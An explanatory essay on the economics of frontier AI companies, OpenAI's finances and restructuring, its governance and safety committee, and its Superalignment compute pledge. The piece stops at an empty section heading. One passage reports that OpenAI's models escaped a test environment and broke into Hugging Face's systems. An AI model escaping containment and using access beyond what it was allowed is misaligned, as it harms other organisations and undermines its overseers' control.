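# Economies of scale and revenue pressure at frontier AI companies, and what they mean for safety

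## What frontier AI costs, and why the companies need to be large

Frontier AI companies train models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, do little else. Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of larger companies, and Meta builds models alongside its social networks. All of them spend billions of dollars on a model before anyone pays to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have covered these upfront costs mostly with investors' money, and have led investors and suppliers to expect very large sales later.

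A company has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as sales grow, because some costs stay the same and are spread over more units. It is under revenue pressure when it needs a certain level of sales to cover its costs, meet its contracts or satisfy its investors' expectations. AI companies want to be large because of economies of scale, and they face revenue pressure once they have spent as much as a larger company would. Both matter for AI safety because the same companies decide how long to test a model, how much computing power to give to research on preventing harm, and whether to hold a product back.

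### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a company serves, while a variable cost rises with each one. A newspaper pays its reporters the same amount whether it sells a thousand copies or a million, but it has to buy paper for every copy. In AI, the main fixed cost is research, including training models. Training begins with pretraining on large amounts of data and continues with further stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted behaviour. The main variable cost is inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests or do work. Answering ten times as many questions takes roughly ten times as many chips.

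A cost is "fixed" here if the number of customers does not determine its size. A company can still double its research budget in a year, and several have more than doubled theirs.

Research and inference both use compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. In *Compute Accounts for the Majority of Expenses of AI Companies* (2026), the research group Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies for which it could find figures: Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

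| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5bn | $53m | $27m |
| Total expenses | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

All three companies spent more than half of their money on compute. They differed most in how much went to inference. Anthropic, which had by far the most customers, spent over a quarter of its budget serving them. Z.ai spent 3 percent, so its costs would have been nearly the same without any customers.

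The Anthropic column is the least certain. Epoch AI built it from press reports of Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections from December 2025, and calls it somewhat speculative. Anthropic's expenses came to about twice its revenue, compared with six times at MiniMax and more than eleven times at Z.ai. (Epoch AI's short summary of the data gives two to three times for all three companies, which fits only Anthropic.) Spending has since grown a great deal. Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433m in all of 2023.

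Most research compute is used for work other than training the models that customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs that produced released models. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the companies never released. A rival who learns which ideas worked can skip much of the experimenting, so Denain and Wu predicted that followers would put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fit the prediction but Z.ai did not, and with three companies and wide error bars they drew no firm conclusion. If the prediction does hold more generally, the leading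 company pays a fixed cost that its followers partly avoid.

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38bn to build and $0.9bn a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anyone who spends that much up front wants a tenant for years, so AI companies sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity over several years. Such a contract can turn a variable cost into a fixed one, because the company owes the money however many customers it has.

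### How quickly a model loses its value

An AI company has less time to recover the cost of a model than a manufacturer has to recover the cost of a factory, because newer models soon do the same work for less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

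The cost of matching a new score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 66 percent a quarter. Two years later the rate is 32 percent. Roodman and Bye suggest this may be because a company can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly, before competition and better technology bring the price down. At that initial rate, a task that sells for $1 while only one model can do it would sell for 34 cents after three months and about 12 cents after six.

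These figures are rough. Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of what customers buy, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge, and one reader of their article, Nils Lehr, objected that prices fall partly because investors are subsidising users. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate academic paper, estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. Even at that rate, a company selling last year's capability soon competes with offers at a fifth of its price or less.

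Falling costs also help the leaders in one respect. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) observes that frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so open models, which anyone can download, are less of a threat than they seem. But a company gets this advantage by developing new models, so it cannot stop paying for research. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI similarly noted that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and that a company that stopped improving its models would struggle to keep its place in the market.

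### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI has not published audited accounts, but in June 2026 the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them for 2024 and 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported revenue of $13.07bn for 2025. Expenses that year were $7.5bn in cost of revenue, $19.18bn in research and development, $5.73bn in sales and marketing, and $1.57bn in administration. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the figures. Tolomia adds that OpenAI's internal revenue target for the year was only $10bn, so weak sales do not explain the loss.

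Cost of revenue is the cost of delivering what customers bought, and in this case it is probably mostly inference. Subtracting it from revenue leaves gross profit, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the gross margin:

$13.07bn − $7.5bn = $5.57bn, and $5.57bn ÷ $13.07bn ≈ 43 percent.

Each dollar of sales therefore left about 43 cents to pay for everything else. At that margin, covering the research bill would have taken about $45bn of revenue ($19.18bn ÷ 0.426), and covering research and marketing together would have taken about $58bn. In the next table, only sales change, while the research bill and the margin stay at their 2025 levels.

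| Revenue | Research cost per dollar of revenue | Gross profit | Left after research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.07bn (actual) | $1.47 | $5.6bn | −$13.6bn |
| $26bn | $0.74 | $11.1bn | −$8.1bn |
| $45bn | $0.43 | $19.2bn | about 0 |
| $58bn | $0.33 | $24.7bn | $5.5bn |

The whole case for being large is that the research costs the same in every row, and a company with four or five times the sales can afford it.

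However, research costs have been rising. In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of $3.7bn, a cost of revenue of $2.65bn and research costs of $7.81bn. The same arithmetic gives a margin of 28 percent and a revenue target of about $27.5bn, which OpenAI missed by about $24bn. In 2025 its revenue more than tripled, its margin improved greatly, and its research cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.11 to $1.47, as one would expect from economies of scale. But it also spent two and a half times as much on research, so the target rose to $45bn and OpenAI finished the year about $32bn short.

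The pattern continued in 2026. In the first quarter OpenAI spent $8.6bn on research at a gross margin of 39 percent, according to the Chinese business journalist Zhang Beibei (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*. At that margin, OpenAI would need about $88bn in revenue to cover four such quarters of research alone. By the end of September its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50bn, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That would have been enough to cover its 2025 research bill. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss still rose from $10.1bn in the second quarter to $10.9bn in the third, although the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted figure leaves out share awards to staff, which came to another $2.6bn, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*.

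Revenue can catch up with costs as sales grow. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the same quarter, with an operating loss of $567m on revenue of about $17bn. OpenAI, though, had settled much of its spending in advance. It had committed to about $50bn of compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount, by Epoch AI's estimate, while its revenue for the first nine months was about $22bn.

OpenAI's sales also fell short of expectations. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) reports that the company's September run rate was about $50bn, after it had indicated to investors that the figure would be $70bn. The rate was still about $50bn at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*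 (2026). OpenAI was growing fast, but its plans required it to grow faster.

### Why the reported loss was $38.5bn

Many headlines about OpenAI's 2025 accounts reported the net loss of $38.5bn, nearly twice the operating loss of $20.92bn implied by the figures above. The operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue. The net loss also includes changes in the value of financial claims on the company, which were very large in 2025 because OpenAI was converting from a nonprofit structure to a for-profit one.

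Investors held interests that could convert into shares, and OpenAI had also issued warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. OpenAI carried these claims as liabilities, so when their value rose by $41.55bn, it recorded a loss of that amount, although no cash left the business. After interest and smaller items, its total net loss was $60.35bn. It assigned $21.82bn of that to other holders of stakes in the group, which left $38.53bn for the company itself.

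The $20.92bn operating loss is the better guide to revenue pressure because the costs behind it recur every year. TechSpot puts the underlying loss closer to $8bn after excluding the one-time adjustment, but the operating loss never included that adjustment.

### How revenue pressure could reach safety

These figures show roughly how much money depends on decisions in which safety is one of several considerations, but none of them is evidence that a company has neglected safety. Revenue pressure could affect those decisions through compute, time and authority.

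Safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm, often needs the same chips as research to make models more capable and as inference, which brings in revenue. A manager who spends 1% of a $50bn compute budget, or $500m, on safety experiments can say what the company gives up in training runs or customers served, but will find it much harder to say what it gains. Such spending is easy to cut when sales fall short. OpenAI has already dropped projects, including its video model Sora, while narrowing its focus to core products. But Sora was a product, so its closure is weak evidence of how safety research would fare.

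Delaying a release for testing also costs money. Testing a model takes days or weeks, and a company can charge the most for a new capability in the first months. At the initial rate of price decline that Roodman and Bye found, a month's delay would cost a company about 30 percent of the price it could have charged, provided that competitors reach the same level in the meantime. If no competitor is close, waiting costs far less. How long a company tests may therefore depend on how close it thinks its rivals are, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. The company also has to keep covering its expenses while it waits. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 averaged nearly $120m a day.

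A safety team may find a serious problem but lack the power to delay a launch, and refusing to launch becomes harder as more people count on the revenue. Some of those people are outside the company. OpenAI's suppliers have planned around its future payments, and Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, warned that shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other technology companies could plunge if OpenAI failed to pay. Technology shares fell in early December 2026 on news that OpenAI had missed revenue targets, according to a Guardian story quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026).

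OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If shareholders complain that the board turned down a profitable launch, the directors can point to that duty. But the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so a board that approves every launch may also satisfy the duty. The legal form also doesn't determine who appoints the directors or who can remove them.

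Advertising is a mild example of financial pressure overriding a company's stated reluctance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a "last resort". *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company began showing ads in February 2026. By August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1bn a year. The losses probably caused the change of mind, though this is an inference. Showing ads is much less serious than an unsafe launch, which a company might well resist more firmly.

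### The argument that revenue makes AI safer

Large revenues are arguably good for safety, because safety research is also largely a fixed cost. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users costs about as much to develop for a thousand customers as for a billion. A $500m safety programme would have taken almost 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, but it would take 1 percent of annual revenue of $50bn. Some safety research also requires studying a frontier model, and a company that cannot afford to build one must rely on someone else for access.

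On this view, the danger is too little revenue. A company that covers its costs can put off a launch for a month and absorb the loss, while one that needs new investors by the spring may feel that it cannot. OpenAI's difficulties in 2026 would then be a reason to want its sales to grow or its spending to slow. The weakness in this argument is that if a company puts each increase in revenue into a still larger research budget, it may never reach the point where it can comfortably afford a delay. Much depends on whether managers keep new revenue in reserve or use it to justify more spending.

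Customers may want some of the same things as safety staff. OpenAI now earns most of its revenue from businesses, according to its president, and a bank that lets an AI agent handle payments has strong reasons to want one that follows instructions and does not invent figures. Zhang attributes some of Anthropic's hold on clients in finance and law to a compliance promise that its coding tool does not touch customers' data. Care can therefore help sell a model, at least when a failure would hurt the buyer, but it helps less when the failure would hurt someone else. A firm that uses a model to write software gains little from the model's refusal to help a stranger build a weapon, and may be annoyed if the model refuses too often. For such harms, customers' demand for reliability is a poor substitute for regulation or an AI company's own restraint.

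The last part of the argument is that being at the frontier gives a careful company influence. It is likely to meet dangerous capabilities early, while there is still time to study them. It can attract researchers and inform governments, and its rivals may copy its precautions. If it withdrew, its customers and investors would probably move to a competitor, and the technology would arrive anyway, perhaps a little later and in less careful hands. If Denain and Wu are right to suspect that following is cheap, a withdrawal would cause little delay, which supports the argument up to a point. But cheap following also weakens the argument, because whatever a careful company discovers at the frontier makes the same step cheaper for everyone behind it, including companies that take fewer precautions. A company also keeps its influence only by staying at the frontier, so it must keep raising and spending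 the sums that create the revenue pressure. The argument is therefore strongest for a company that has actually given up sales or its lead for safety, and much weaker for one that has only said it would.

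## How OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company preparing to sell shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By December 2026 it was a for-profit company worth more than $1tn on paper and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, both times saying it needed more money than the old structure could raise. A nonprofit board has formally stayed in charge throughout, but each funding round has added investors who stand to lose money if the board says no.

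### Donations and capped profits

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI loosely means AI that can do most work at least as well as people can. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, OpenAI was under no pressure to produce a return, but it also could not attract investors by offering one. Musk gave $38m in the first years, according to the Associated Press (2026). OpenAI lost that much about every six hours in the third quarter of 2026.

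In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in compute and staff. It knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much money and still put its mission first. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control.

An investor in the first round could earn up to 100 times the original investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, a $10m investment would reach the cap after returning $1bn. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds and negotiated them with each investor. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then. The table compares the first-round cap with an illustrative cap of five times the investment.

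| Total return on $10m | Investor keeps (100x cap) | Nonprofit gets | Investor keeps (5x cap) | Nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $40m | $0 | $40m | $0 |
| $500m | $500m | $0 | $50m | $450m |
| $3bn | $1bn | $2bn | $50m | $2.95bn |

A cap on returns of 100 times the investment matters only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in the world, as OpenAI did. If OpenAI was worth about $3bn in 2019, the earliest stakes would have reached the cap at a valuation of roughly $300bn, ignoring dilution. OpenAI reached that valuation in 2025, but it had already loosened the rule. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years.

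Under the 2019 structure, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. OpenAI LP then had about 100 employees and was not working on commercial products. It hoped to create safe AGI first and only then figure out how to make a return.

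### Microsoft, and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Microsoft invested $1bn in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed about $13bn in total by 2023. OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI planned to license some of its technology to pay for research, and said it would refuse any licence that went against its mission. OpenAI mostly needed computing power, which Microsoft sells, so its largest investor was also its main supplier.

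On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not need any investor's permission, but nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

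The evidence is mixed on whether this was a case of safety losing to money. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its authority, and that the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or finances. At a trial in 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct if it were proven, as Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury never ruled on whether Altman had done what Molo alleged.

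Whatever the cause, the board could not keep the dismissal in place. In 2019 OpenAI had offered startup-like equity to attract staff, and by 2023 that equity was worth a great deal. The board relied on employees to build the models and on one company to supply the computers, so it had less power than its legal documents suggested.

### Money that depended on a new structure

OpenAI next planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI also had to satisfy California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

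Investors were already putting in money on the assumption that the change would happen. In October 2024 they provided $6.6bn, on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a $40bn round, providing $30bn itself and finding other investors for the rest. The group would pay $10bn in April and $30bn in December, but the December payment could fall to $10bn if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Half of the $40bn therefore depended on a legal change that either attorney general could try to block.

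Opposition was also growing, and in April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the petition as based on "serious misconceptions". But OpenAI had already conceded the main point in early May, when it announced, after talks with both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control. On the day of that announcement, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* whether OpenAI now owed investors $26.6bn, presumably the $6.6bn from 2024 plus the $20bn that was in doubt at SoftBank.

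OpenAI completed a revised conversion two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December. Investors seem to have cared more about owning ordinary shares with no cap than about getting rid of the nonprofit. SoftBank's deadline may have helped the attorneys general, because OpenAI had $20bn to lose if they held out until January.

### What the nonprofit kept

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got 26 percent of it, Microsoft got about 27 percent, and employees and other investors got the rest. The attorneys general had agreed to let OpenAI drop its profit caps, as Obsolete reported.

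The Foundation thus gave up its claim on all profits above the caps in return for an ordinary stake, then worth about $130bn, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders imagined. The deal also removed a barrier to OpenAI raising money. As part of it, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

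Both states attached conditions. Delaware listed its own in a public statement, and OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under both, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This is much stricter than the normal rule for a public benefit corporation, which requires directors to balance the two. If directors follow the stricter rule, sales lost to a delayed launch should play no part in deciding whether a model is safe enough. However, neither document defines a safety or security issue, so a board that considers a launch date a commercial matter can still weigh shareholders' interests when setting it.

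The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

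The Foundation controls the company through a special type of share, Class N, which gives it the exclusive power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although neither state describes that power as exclusive. The Foundation would lose its control if it gave up the shares, which its own board can decide to do. It must tell California's attorney general 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the Class N rights. The attorney general gets no automatic veto but would have time to go to court.

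| Power | Who holds it | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | Foundation | Two new directors in July 2026, on both boards |
| Remove the company's directors | Foundation | None since the conversion |
| Require safeguards, or delay or halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | Two formal requests for delay |
| Approve a new mission, a sale of the company, or new shares that can vote on directors | Foundation | None |

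### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, quotes the transcript and regards these delays as encouraging.

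This sworn testimony from the person who runs the committee is the best public evidence that its power is real, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The delays may have held back sales for months or only a few days, and some may have come before the conversion. There is no public evidence that the committee has ever permanently stopped a release.

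The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

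The two boards also consist of nearly the same people. In September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, though OpenAI had promised to have a second such director by late October. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and each runs a business that is an OpenAI customer. If the Foundation overruled the company, most of its directors would therefore be overruling a board they sit on.

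### Musk's lawsuit

Kolter and Taylor were testifying in a case that could have undone the conversion. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of the conversion. OpenAI replied that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

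After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal and called the result "a calendar technicality", PBS reported. The judge thought there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026), so an appeal may be difficult. The ruling removed a large obstacle to a sale of shares, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity.

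### The money OpenAI raised and still needs

Without the caps, OpenAI raised far more than before. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110bn of new investment in February, with $50bn from Amazon and $30bn each from SoftBank and Nvidia. Further investors brought the round to $122bn. Investors had valued OpenAI at $730bn before the round, so the new money brought its valuation to the much-quoted $852bn. On the day of the February announcement, OpenAI also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing power from Nvidia, so some of the money will return to these two investors as sales. They therefore benefit from OpenAI's growth as both shareholders and suppliers.

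On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. A confidential submission lets the regulator review a draft before investors see it. OpenAI had not decided when to list and saw some advantages in staying private (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman then ruled out 2026 (The Information, *OpenAI’s Next Round*), and in November Brockman said that OpenAI would be ready in 2027.

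In the meantime OpenAI has had to rely on private investors. According to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026), it sought about $30bn in the autumn, partly in case the listing was delayed. By early November it had reportedly raised $11bn at a valuation of $1.25tn (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It then cut its target to $20bn and was still struggling to reach it in December.

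Its plans changed repeatedly during the year:

| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending to 2030 | about $600bn (February) | about $856bn (July) |
| Cash shortfall, 2026–2030 | about $305bn (May) | $278bn (July) |
| Cash shortfall, 2026 alone | $25bn (February) | $45bn (December) |
| Size of the latest funding round | $30bn | up to $20bn |
| Valuation sought in that round | $1.4tn | $1.25tn |

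The compute and five-year cash figures come from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The July compute figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure than the February one, which could explain part of the increase. According to Stan, the cash shortfall shrank even though spending rose because OpenAI's partners are paying for much of the construction. The other changes come from *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026), which summarizes other outlets' reports. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI has actually committed to about $750bn of compute by the end of the decade.

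The July plan assumed that revenue would rise from about $36bn in 2026 to $350bn in 2030, or about 77 percent a year. Instead, run-rate revenue stalled at about $50bn in the autumn. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the stall partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the company's newest model. OpenAI's run-rate revenue from businesses still doubled in the third quarter, and advertising reached a rate of $3bn a year.

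Run-rate figures are shaky evidence. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates its run rate by combining current subscriptions with a forecast of how much customers will use its products. The company declined to explain its method to Forlini. A public S-1 would have to contain audited accounts.

OpenAI had about $130bn on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for almost three years at the 2026 rate, so it can afford to delay a model by a month. But the July plan implied a further shortfall of roughly $250bn by 2030, nearly twice what it had in September, and slower sales would increase it. OpenAI would have more trouble if investors concluded, shortly before a listing, that growth had stopped than from a short delay. A successful new model is the obvious way to reassure them, but the Safety and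 Security Committee can hold new models back.

### Whether the mission needed the conversion

Altman argued at the trial that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). On this view, if OpenAI had kept its original nonprofit form, it would have had a purer structure but no influence, because others would have built AGI without it. The conversion also enriched the Foundation, whose stake was worth close to $200bn by September 2026. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1bn within a year on causes such as curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

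The costs of frontier AI support Altman's claim that OpenAI needed investors. They do not show that OpenAI had to end the nonprofit's control, as it first proposed, since investors put in $122bn with that control still in place. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to remove the caps on investors' returns. A cap of five times would still have allowed a good return, since someone who invested at a valuation of $852bn could have kept every gain until OpenAI was worth over $4tn. But the same investor could have bought shares in a competitor with no cap, and OpenAI never tested whether enough people would have accepted a cap.

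Critics also object that OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. In its charter, it still promises to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project gets close to AGI first. Keeping that promise would be extremely expensive for a company with $750bn of compute commitments, and OpenAI has given little public sign of how it would do so.

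Others doubt that the Foundation controls much in practice. The critic Robert Weissman called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony has since provided a little evidence that it has. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* argues that no Delaware public benefit corporation has ever been held liable for neglecting its public mission, and that enforcement now falls more to shareholders than to public agencies. This objection has some force, although California can still take OpenAI to court over the memorandum. Even campaigners against the restructuring thought the attorneys general had improved it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial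 improvement on the first plan.

A listing would test these protections again. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares with votes on directors, so under the present rules public shareholders would have no vote on who sits on the board. Anthropic listed in November 2026 with a trust that elects most of its directors, which suggests investors will tolerate such an arrangement. But the Foundation's board could agree to give up the Foundation's rights, and by September OpenAI had not confirmed that either those rights or the safety committee's contract would remain in force after the sale.

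## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute for safety research

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a finished model, but research on making models safe starts long before that, and much of it needs compute. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a large amount of compute for this research. Ten months later it broke up the team at the centre of the promise. By several accounts, the team had never received anything close to that amount.

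### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI named the new team Superalignment. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) warned that existing methods relied on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team gave itself four years to solve the problem. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then run it on vast amounts of compute.

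OpenAI promised safety research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The wording committed OpenAI to less than it might seem. The phrase "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however much it bought later. OpenAI didn't publish that total, so outsiders couldn't calculate a fifth of it, and it set no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing one person familiar with the team, that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

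OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem", not to the Superalignment team alone, and expected many teams to contribute. It described the new work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, which ruled out counting that existing work toward the figure.

An example shows how much the phrase "to date" matters. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year, and that its capacity then tripled every year. (Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI planned to spend roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.) A fifth of the original capacity is 20 units. If OpenAI spread those 20 units over four years, the team would get 5 units a year.

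| Year of the pledge | Total capacity | Share if safety gets 20 units a year | Share if safety gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise with 2 percent of the compute it used over the period, or about 5 percent if capacity had only doubled each year. A promise of 20 percent of each year's compute would have required 540 units in the fourth year instead of 20. OpenAI understandably did not want to commit a fifth of chips it had not yet bought, but a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of a growing company's compute unless the company increases it.

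### Refused requests and the end of the team

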